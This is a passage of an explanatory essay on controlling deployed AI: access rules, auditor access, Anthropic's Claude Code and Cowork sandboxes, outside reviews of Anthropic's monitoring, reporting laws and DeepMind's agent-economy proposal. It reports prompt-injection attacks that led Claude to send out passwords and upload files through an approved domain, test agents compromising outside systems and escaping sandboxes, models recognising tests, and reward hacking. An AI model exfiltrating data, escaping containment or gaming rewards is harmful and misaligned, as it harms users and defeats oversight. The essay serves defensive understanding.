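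Operators also learn from how people use their models, and they can apply those lessons to later ones. OpenAI found that academic tests didn't reflect the misuse it was seeing, so it built its own classifiers for hate speech, violence and other forbidden content, then used them to filter training data for new models. It also learned that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, although it had developed InstructGPT mainly as alignment research. InstructGPT was both safer and more useful, but OpenAI warned that safety and usefulness will sometimes conflict.

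If a capability turns out to be harmful, the operator can withdraw it from everyone. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to act faster for safety or legal reasons. It scheduled API access to its Sora 2 video models to end in September 2026 and listed no replacement. Harmless users also lose a retired model and have to rebuild and retest whatever depended on it, although some may be able to pay for dedicated capacity.

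The customer-facing API doesn't control what OpenAI does with models internally. In 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. The company paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring.

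### Who sets the access rules

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the rules and may not be accountable for them. Shevlane replies that companies don't have to write the rules themselves. Governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, and could require companies to give outside researchers access. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead. Shevlane also suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers, where experts would decide who gets access. This would help academic laboratories that can't afford to run their own API.

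Shevlane also doubts that publishing models distributes power. A person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no power over how others use it. If "democratising" AI means that people decide together how to use it, publication can work against democracy, because no collective decision can bind those who already have a copy. The weakest people also don't necessarily benefit the most. Handcuffs are widely available but mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

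These are good replies to the claim that open release automatically makes society more equal, but they are weaker as a defence of the arrangements that companies actually run. API users, unlike people who have downloaded a model, have no protection from an operator who changes the rules. OpenAI does not allow manual overrides of verification results or give further details about individual decisions, though some applicants can appeal. Government involvement, which extended to approved customer lists in June 2026, reduces the company's power but gives the state the same ability to exclude people.

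### Customers who are also competitors

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, make a more specific complaint about power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models and also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. Businesses paid more than $37 billion for model access in 2025, three times as much as the year before. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so most start-ups can't make their own.

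Their main example is Windsurf, a coding agent that relied partly on Claude. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the company, using the same control that lets an operator stop a hacker. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a business that was about to join a rival.

Ramzanali and Wheeler want neutrality rules like those that once required railways and telephone companies to serve customers without discrimination. The rules would bar a model provider from cutting off a customer for competing with it, giving its own applications better prices or faster service without justification, or using customers' data to copy their products. Congress or US states could pass such rules. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not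 to extend it to generative AI services.

A neutrality rule needn't prevent safety controls, because the proposal bars only "unjust" discrimination. The Windsurf case would be fairly easy to judge, since the stated reason was commercial. A case would be harder to judge if an operator's risk classifier kept stopping a rival's coding agent and rarely stopped the operator's own. The rival would see only errors, and a regulator would need the operator's logs and thresholds to find out whether both products faced the same test. Customers can protect themselves to some extent by supporting several models, as the coding tool Cursor does, but this doesn't help if every leading provider has a competing product.

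### What outside auditors can see

An API that gives customers enough access may not give auditors enough. Researchers using an ordinary API can send questions and read answers but can't see the calculations in between, which is called black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) states the objection in its title. Bau (2024) cites that paper in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* for its survey of the safety-research methods that commercial APIs hinder.

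Good answers during a test show only how a model behaves on the questions asked, and they show even less if the model recognises the test. An auditor who could examine the model's internal activity might find out whether it processes test questions differently. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden, and OpenAI uses it in its own risk assessments. Outsiders will find it harder to use this method on OpenAI's models when self-serve fine-tuning ends.

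Auditors don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed research APIs with deeper access after analysing the methods that AI researchers use. Bau describes a working version called NNsight. For example, a researcher can write code that replaces the output of one layer of a model, records what happens in another and calculates how the change affects the answer. The code runs on a remote computer that holds the model, and the researcher receives only the requested measurements.

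The operator still has to prevent researchers from extracting the weights piece by piece. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the service. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If users could download a combined ten gigabytes a day, copying the model would take at least 200 days, which would give a watchful operator time to notice. Bau also wants neutral organisations to host models, partly because businesses hesitate to share valuable training data with a developer that might compete with them.

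The National Deep Inference Fabric, the US-funded service built around NNsight, set out to host open-weight models, such as Llama 3 405B, that are too big for most universities to run. Bau hopes that the same standards will later support audits of closed models. That would be harder, because the models' developers would have to agree or a government would have to compel them.

Companies have been more willing to let outsiders test a model's behaviour than examine its internals. In 2020, tens of thousands of people applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, and OpenAI started with a very small number of them. Before releasing Astra in 2026, OpenAI had internal and outside testers look for ways round its safeguards. Such tests can uncover a weakness without access to the model's internals, but they can't explain why the model behaves as it does.

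Customers who want to audit their own agents also depend on what the operator shares. An alert from OpenAI's misalignment monitor identifies the request and may give a general category of concern, but it includes no transcript. The alerts do not form a complete audit history, so a business that wants one has to keep its own records of the tools its agent used and the changes it made.

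## Anthropic's sandboxes and monitoring for Claude

An API operator can refuse a request, but it doesn't control the computer where a customer's agent works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often runs on a developer's machine, where it can read and edit files and run commands much as the developer would. A mistaken command could delete a project, and a hijacked agent could send passwords to an attacker.

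At first, Claude Code relied on the developer to prevent this. It could read files freely, but it had to ask before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude can run commands without asking, within limits the developer sets. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how the sandbox works.

### Limits on files and network destinations

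Commands run in the sandbox can write only to the folder where the developer is working and any others the developer adds, and they can connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits, through a feature called Seatbelt on a Mac and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. The limits also cover every program that a command starts, so Claude can't get round them by writing a script and running it.

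Anthropic argues that limits on network access and file access each fail without the other. Programmers often store SSH keys, files that let them log in to other machines without a password. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could read a key and send it to an attacker. Without a file limit, the agent could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. For example, Claude Code loads settings each time it starts, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that a session able to write to those settings could make something run outside the sandbox the next time.

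Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the default limits. Commands can read files but write only inside the working folder, and they have no network access until somebody grants it. The file limit mostly protects the computer from damage, and the network limit stops commands from sending secrets out. A developer who doesn't want Claude to read a particular folder has to block it separately.

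Suppose Claude needs to download a library before it can test a program. The download command can't connect to the internet directly. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic for other programs. The proxy checks the requested domain, such as the library's download site, against an allowlist. It passes the request on if the domain is on the list, and it asks the developer about any new domain. Since the proxy runs outside the sandbox, a command inside can't edit the list or switch the proxy off. A company can also write its own proxy with stricter rules.

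In the cloud version of Claude Code, another proxy handles Git, the program developers use to save and share versions of their code. Claude has only a limited credential inside the sandbox. The proxy checks this credential and what Claude is trying to do, for instance whether it is sending its changes to the branch the user chose. If the checks pass, the proxy adds the real token, which works like a password, and forwards the request to GitHub, the site that stores the code. A hijacked agent can't steal the token because it never enters the sandbox.

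### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, or how many tasks failed because a command couldn't reach a file or a server. The users were Anthropic staff, who presumably know Claude's habits better than most customers do.

Fewer approval prompts can make people safer. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. It noticed the problem within weeks of launching Claude Code. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts, though this alone doesn't prove that they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. The stronger evidence is Anthropic's observation that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

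If a command tries to send a password file to an unapproved server, the sandbox blocks it even if the developer is tired or away. The remaining prompts are also more informative, because many of them concern attempts to exceed the agreed limits.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it is working. They have mostly stopped checking individual actions and intervene when the work goes off track. Anthropic points out that this approach depends on noticing problems in time, which becomes harder as Claude writes more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

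Anthropic has also tried to reduce permission prompts with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. This classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" ones, in which Claude does more than the user wanted. If 10 commands out of 10,000 were overeager, the classifier would miss about two of them and block about 40 harmless commands. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox and says it can't replace one.

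In the laboratory designs of 2016 and 2017, every extra barrier made the AI less useful. Claude Code's sandbox also removes some abilities, but it replaces repeated permission requests, so the agent has more freedom to work than before. Anthropic's staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. The more an agent can do inside its boundary, the more damage a failure there can cause. Anthropic calls this potential damage the "blast radius", and in April 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos Preview's was too large for a general release.

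### Confining the commands or the whole agent

The sandbox described so far applies to the commands that Claude runs. Claude Code also has built-in tools for editing files, can use MCP servers (programs that connect an AI model to outside tools and data), and runs "hooks", which are scripts that start automatically at certain points in a session. With only the command sandbox switched on, all of these still run directly on the developer's computer.

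To confine them as well, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates them from the rest of the computer, but it shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own kernel, so it offers stronger separation. The table compares the arrangements in Anthropic's documentation.

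| Arrangement | What it confines | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed command tool | Commands and the programs they start | Other tools, MCP servers and hooks stay outside. It doesn't run directly on Windows |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole of Claude Code, with the same operating-system features | It is still a test version, and the developer has to configure it |
| Container | The whole of Claude Code, with the project's files made available inside | The developer has to check which files, passwords and networks it can reach |
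| Virtual machine | The whole of Claude Code, on a separate kernel | It takes more work to set up |
| Cloud session | The whole of Claude Code, on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages | It requires a Claude subscription and usually a GitHub account |

The command sandbox is convenient for a developer at the computer, but Anthropic does not consider it sufficient for an unattended agent. Claude Code's "dangerously skip permissions" setting turns off nearly all permission prompts, and Anthropic tells people to use it only when the whole agent runs inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

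A standard container isolates Claude Code more strongly than the command sandbox does, but it is harder to enforce. A company can require the sandbox through settings that employees can't loosen, because Claude Code itself applies them. Claude Code also runs without a container, so to stop employees from starting it outside one, the company has to control what they can install on their computers.

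All these arrangements leave some risk. Anthropic states that an agent with any permitted outside connection can leak whatever data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can damage the project's code. The damage may also appear later, when somebody runs that code on an ordinary computer. Under every arrangement, with or without a sandbox, the developer's instructions and the files Claude reads still go to the company that runs the model, which is either Anthropic or another provider the customer has chosen.

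### Three products with different limits

Anthropic sets different limits for its web, coding and desktop products, based partly on how well each product's users can judge what an agent is about to do.

On claude.ai, the website where most people chat with Claude, the model can also write and run code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container can't reach the user's files, so little can happen to the user's computer, and Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and keep customers' sessions apart. But Claude can't work directly on the user's folders, and it has no lasting workspace because the container disappears after the session.

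Claude Code needs access to a real computer to be very useful to programmers. Anthropic at first thought it could rely on programmers to approve commands, because they can read them and already install software from strangers several times a week. It added the sandbox later, after users developed approval fatigue.

Claude Cowork does general office work on a user's desktop. Many of its users don't know how to interpret a command, so asking them to approve one wouldn't protect them. Anthropic therefore runs Cowork's code in a virtual machine that can access only a folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, and keeps passwords outside it. The user can let Claude read a folder without changing it, or change files without deleting them. An administrator can restrict which folders employees may share.

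The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, including the part that decides what to do next. This design was unusually strict because no program outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help fix it. Anthropic moved the deciding part outside and kept running code inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine and some of them needed to reach programs elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic believes that moving the deciding part reduced security only slightly. Moving the local servers leaves administrators to decide which ones they trust.

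The sandbox also has to be active before anything dangerous happens. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code processed some settings in a project folder before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker who had written those settings could run a program on the user's computer before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first.

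### What an approved connection allows

Marc Brooker made a general case for this kind of design in *Agent Safety is a Box* in January 2026. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, works on the safety of AI agents, and Amazon sells the products the essay uses as examples. People want agents because they can find their own way to a goal when something unexpected happens. Instructions and training that limit how an agent thinks tend to reduce this flexibility and still can't guarantee what it will do. Brooker would rather leave the agent free to think and put exact limits on its actions in a layer outside it.

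In Brooker's design, the agent works in an isolated environment whose only opening is a gateway. The gateway controls which tools the agent gets and checks each use of a tool against a written policy. If a shop's policy allows one refund per order, capped at the original price, the shop knows the most that refunds could cost even if an attacker completely controls the agent.

But the guarantee covers only the rules written into the policy. A gateway with this rule would still let the agent refund a customer who had no right to the money. Brooker's sample policy is looser than the rule in the example, because it only requires each refund to be below 500. A thousand refunds of 499 would all pass, for a total of 499,000. Someone has to think of limiting the number of refunds and add that limit to the policy.

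Anthropic's experience supports Brooker's main point. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier for suspicious instructions had little evidence of an attack, because the request came from Claude's legitimate user and looked like routine work. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the passwords out of Claude's reach would still have stopped the theft.

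An allowlist can also let data out through an approved domain. Cowork must be able to contact Anthropic's API, so the API's domain was on its allowlist. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude would follow the instructions, read other files in the folder and upload them to that account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

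Anthropic now treats each entry on its allowlist as permission to use everything the domain offers, including file uploads to other people's accounts. Previously, it had thought of the entries as safe places. It fixed the upload problem with a proxy that accepts only the credential for that Cowork session. Anthropic's servers could not have made this check, because they could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

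Brooker mentions the danger that a tool may have unexpected side effects, but expects that most cloud services already limit their users strictly, because their designers assume that some users are hostile. That assumption was not enough in the Cowork case. Anthropic's API stored files for whoever held a valid key, as it was designed to do, and could not detect that the files belonged to somebody else.

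When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in 2025, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated" and could not affect the user's overall security. The Cowork case suggests this was too confident. Anthropic's later documentation, which warns about any permitted connection, is more accurate. Training makes such attacks less likely to succeed. On one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Those rates are still a risk for a company whose agent reads thousands of documents from strangers.

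### Whether outsiders can check the monitoring

Isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies run security software on their employees' computers to detect intrusions, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Even a complete log may not reveal an attack. If a poisoned web page causes an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows an authorised request that succeeded. For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect what a tool returns before Claude reads it, although this slows the agent down.

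Outsiders can examine the local sandbox because Anthropic has published its runtime code. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, often complains that sandbox makers document their products too poorly for anyone to know how far to trust them, but praised Anthropic's May 2026 account as an exception.

It is much harder for outsiders to check how Anthropic monitors Claude inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that a misaligned model is less likely to cause a catastrophe when customers use it than when Anthropic does. For internal use, the report describes automated monitors that review records of what Claude has done, and measures that can block an action beforehand, including sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes.

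Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in its August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. The company also disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. That classifier has a different job from the monitors that look for misbehaviour by Claude, but the case shows that a safeguard can fail for a long time without its operator noticing.

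In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

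They also thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report. Other readers therefore can't judge those examples. METR (2026) had already questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough in its March review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

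If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it may not stay low as they improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Monitoring that is good enough for today's models could quickly become inadequate, so METR's doubts about whether Anthropic would detect the change matter more than its agreement that the risk is low now.

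For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the monitoring, as Anthropic described it, supported the company's conclusion, but they did not test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

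Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic has therefore started giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues began under the older terms, so it doesn't show how well the new ones work.

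METR had more access for its November assessment of Anthropic's progress. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important points.

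*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic's announcement, argues that METR is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

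The October review criticised Anthropic on important points, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The review doesn't answer the objection that METR lacks authority. METR can tell the public that the monitoring looks weak, but it can't make Anthropic improve the monitoring or delay a model until Anthropic does.

### What companies must report

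Governments do have that kind of authority, and two sets of rules now require some reporting. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

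Under the law, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

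The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The deadline it sets for a first report depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days if someone has died, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

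Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and OpenAI's disclosures the same year show that models under test at both companies reached real systems outside their sandboxes. A company's duty to report such an event depends on the harm it causes and the risk it reveals, so a model could leave its sandbox without either set of rules requiring a report.

The rules also leave companies much discretion over internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

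The public will learn little from the California reports, because they are exempt from the state's public-records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. The state can still question a developer about an incident that nobody else knows of, but both sets of deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. If the company's monitoring misses an incident, as one of Anthropic's classifiers missed material for eleven months, it may have nothing to report until somebody else notices the harm.

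## Google DeepMind's proposal for a sandbox economy

Claude Code's sandbox limits what one agent can do to one computer. Agents that stay within their individual limits can still cause trouble together, for example if thousands of them sell the same thing at the same moment. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore propose a boundary around the market in which agents trade. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business with one another. They want people to design its rules, money and connections to the ordinary economy.

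In one of the proposal's examples, two people's AI agents try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user mostly wants to be near the beach, and the other wants good public transport. The first user's agent might give way, and the second agent would pay it in a currency that only agents use. The first agent could spend this money later on a request that matters more to its user.

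### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is deliberate if people build it for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grows out of many separate decisions to use agents. Permeability, which is a matter of degree, is how easily effects cross the economy's boundary. An economy of either origin can be permeable or impermeable.

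| Origin | Impermeable boundary | Permeable boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Researchers simulate a market with invented shops, customers and money | A company opens a marketplace where agents hire one another and pay for real services |
| Spontaneous | Agents inside a company start trading turns on a shared computer, and nobody outside accepts the turns as payment | Sellers' pricing programs start reacting to one another on an existing website |

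A deliberate, permeable marketplace already exists. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one where agents hire each other and settle payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

The pricing programs are also a real case. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used algorithms that tracked each other's prices for an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, and the price eventually reached $23,698,655.93 (Baronchelli, 2026, *Who governs the swarm?*). The trade in computer turns is a made-up example, because a real spontaneous economy that stays sealed is hard to find. Tomašev and colleagues suggest only that some separation might arise by itself if people and AI systems have practical difficulty dealing with one another.

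### Why the default is permeable

Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, with a highly permeable boundary. Businesses in many industries are adopting agents, and shared standards make it easier for agents to deal with one another. Google's Agent2Agent, for example, lets agents from different makers communicate. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to cut transaction costs dramatically, since an agent can search, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf.

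Most of these savings depend on contact with the ordinary economy. In the holiday example, the agents can use their own currency to settle who gets the room, but the hotel has to pay its staff in dollars. Tomašev and colleagues therefore write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", which was also the problem with the sealed laboratory box.

The DeepMind researchers call permeability a collective property because it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it. Suppose ten booking sites agree to accept only agent credits, which convert slowly into dollars. An eleventh site that takes dollars directly from agents will attract the agents' business, giving the other ten a reason to leave the agreement. A company that seals off only its own agents loses customers and hardly changes the permeability of the whole economy.

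A law could bind all eleven sites at once, and Tomašev and colleagues mention that governments might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. But some developers want the opposite. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, have identities independent of any human operator and trade in a global market without anyone's permission. If such a market succeeded, an owner who disliked the sandbox's rules could send an agent there.

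The DeepMind proposal recommends open standards, so that agents from any provider can find each other, negotiate and trade, and it warns against closed "walled gardens". Open standards help competition, but they give failures more ways to spread. One way to limit that risk while keeping standards open is to let agents communicate freely but restrict the points where money changes from one currency to another.

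### Currencies, auctions, missions and credentials

A separate agent currency would help insulate everybody else's money from rapid trading by agents. People could still exchange it for ordinary money, perhaps to buy computing time or to give an agent a budget for actions in the real world. Tomašev and colleagues want these exchanges to be regulated, possibly with some human oversight. They also consider many specialised currencies, so that trouble in one is less likely to spread to the others.

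The proposal draws on community currencies, local forms of money that already exist. In a time bank, for instance, people earn credit for hours spent helping others. Some designers would forbid exchanging community currency for other money, to keep the benefits local. Tomašev and colleagues mention a looser rule that permits exchange up to a fairly low limit.

The agents could spend their currency in auctions for scarce resources, such as computing power, private datasets or a place at the front of a queue. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would start with the same amount, and each agent would bid according to how much its user wanted something. The result is fair, by Dworkin's "envy test", if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One agent pays 80 for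 computing time, leaving its user with 20 credits, and the other pays 30 for a dataset, leaving its user with 70. The auction passes the test if neither user would prefer to swap both purchases and remaining credits with the other.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources, so equal budgets don't guarantee a fair contest. People who have no agent, or don't want one, need some other way to be heard. Current standards for agent commerce don't resolve either problem. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of market design, Aldridge (2026) calls allocation, meaning who gets what, the missing layer. Aldridge asks whether a market can allocate goods efficiently and fairly if participants don't reveal everything they know and want. New technology has changed how much the known impossibility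 results constrain markets, but those results still hold.

Mission economies would direct agents towards a public goal, such as dealing with climate change or a pandemic, by paying them for progress. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on using public policy to shape markets. Payment would have to depend on each agent's contribution. If one agent answers a user's question with help from three others, the system should trace how much each of them contributed and divide the credit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with small supervised trials, for example on a university's electricity grid, a city's delivery robots or the water supply of a farming district.

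They also report that mission policies have not yet produced results in many areas where people have proposed them. They cite Kirchherr and colleagues, who object that such policies rest on unexamined values, rely on top-down direction, involve too few kinds of people, pick winners and have unintended effects. For instance, an environmental mission might slow a poorer country's growth.

Agents can also engage in reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended work. If the trial in the farming district paid agents for lower readings on the water meters, an agent could earn as much by tampering with a meter as by saving water. Anyone who sets up a mission economy therefore needs both a goal that people support and a measure of success that is hard to fake.

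Verifiable credentials are digitally signed statements that a reader can check for tampering. A marketplace might issue one to a seller's agent after 500 completed orders. The agent keeps the credential and shows it to a buyer's agent, which checks the signature but must still decide whether to trust the marketplace. A portfolio of credentials from different issuers would give an agent a reputation that other agents can read, in addition to whatever identity system the market uses for safety.

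Equal budgets make credentials more important, because one person could open a thousand accounts and collect a thousand budgets. Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different human. A user could get this proof from a network of people who vouch for one another, or from an iris scan. For negotiations, they recommend zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could then show that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its whole budget, which a seller might use to charge more.

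### Contagion and the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a large automated programme for selling shares interacted with high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell in fractions of a second. According to Baronchelli's summary, US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Tomašev and colleagues use this "flash crash" as a warning, because the algorithms were far simpler than today's agents and people still couldn't react in time. They argue that a similar event in a highly permeable agent economy could cause widespread financial harm outside it.

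Baronchelli adds that speed is more dangerous when everyone reacts alike. A market with millions of participants can behave like one with a handful if they all think the same way. Some evidence suggests that copies of one AI model do this. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026. When 30 agents started work at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents that couldn't communicate had to share limited bandwidth. Each wrote a program that requested it 30 times a second, and only 117 of their 2.4 million requests succeeded. The second result comes from a single run. All the agents were versions of Claude, so a market with agents from several companies might be less uniform.

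A limit on currency exchange could slow the spread of a crash. In a hypothetical economy where agents hold credits worth $100 million, the rules might allow at most 2%, or $2 million, to be converted to dollars each day. A crash as fast as the one in 2010 might use up that allowance within seconds, but conversion would then stop until the next day, giving people time to find out what had happened.

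The drawback is that cashing out the whole $100 million at 2% a day takes 50 days. A business with $1 million in credits and a proportional share of the allowance can withdraw only $20,000 a day, even if its suppliers want the full amount this week. If the limit were 2% of the remaining balance instead of the original sum, about $36 million would still be inside the sandbox after 50 days.

The limit also covers only one route out of the market. If the credits lose half their value, their holders are $50 million poorer, no matter how few dollars have crossed the boundary. Some may then cancel orders or fail to repay loans in the ordinary economy, and others may sell their credits at a discount outside the official exchange. People who know about the limit also have a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble, before a queue forms. Preventing losses inside the market requires other measures,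 such as automatic trading halts.

In a simulation for *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three types of trading agent: one looked for rational profits from price differences, one manipulated the market and one followed the herd. Herd-followers caused the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, and manipulators caused the fewest but longest. Zheng concludes that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover. A conversion limit is a different kind of rule, but it is also uniform. It works well against a panic that ends within a day, but a panic that lasts for weeks can still drain most of the market.

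### Unequal agents

Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They fear that wealthy people could buy better agents, use them to make more money and then buy still better ones. Because agents can also negotiate far more often than people do, small advantages could add up quickly.

Anthropic tested part of this with real people and belongings in December 2025. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled on the company's chat platform with no human involvement. The researchers ran the market four times with the same participants. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance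 of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one all-Opus run, which numbered 186 and were worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than 10% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen.

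The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Baronchelli points out that people could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

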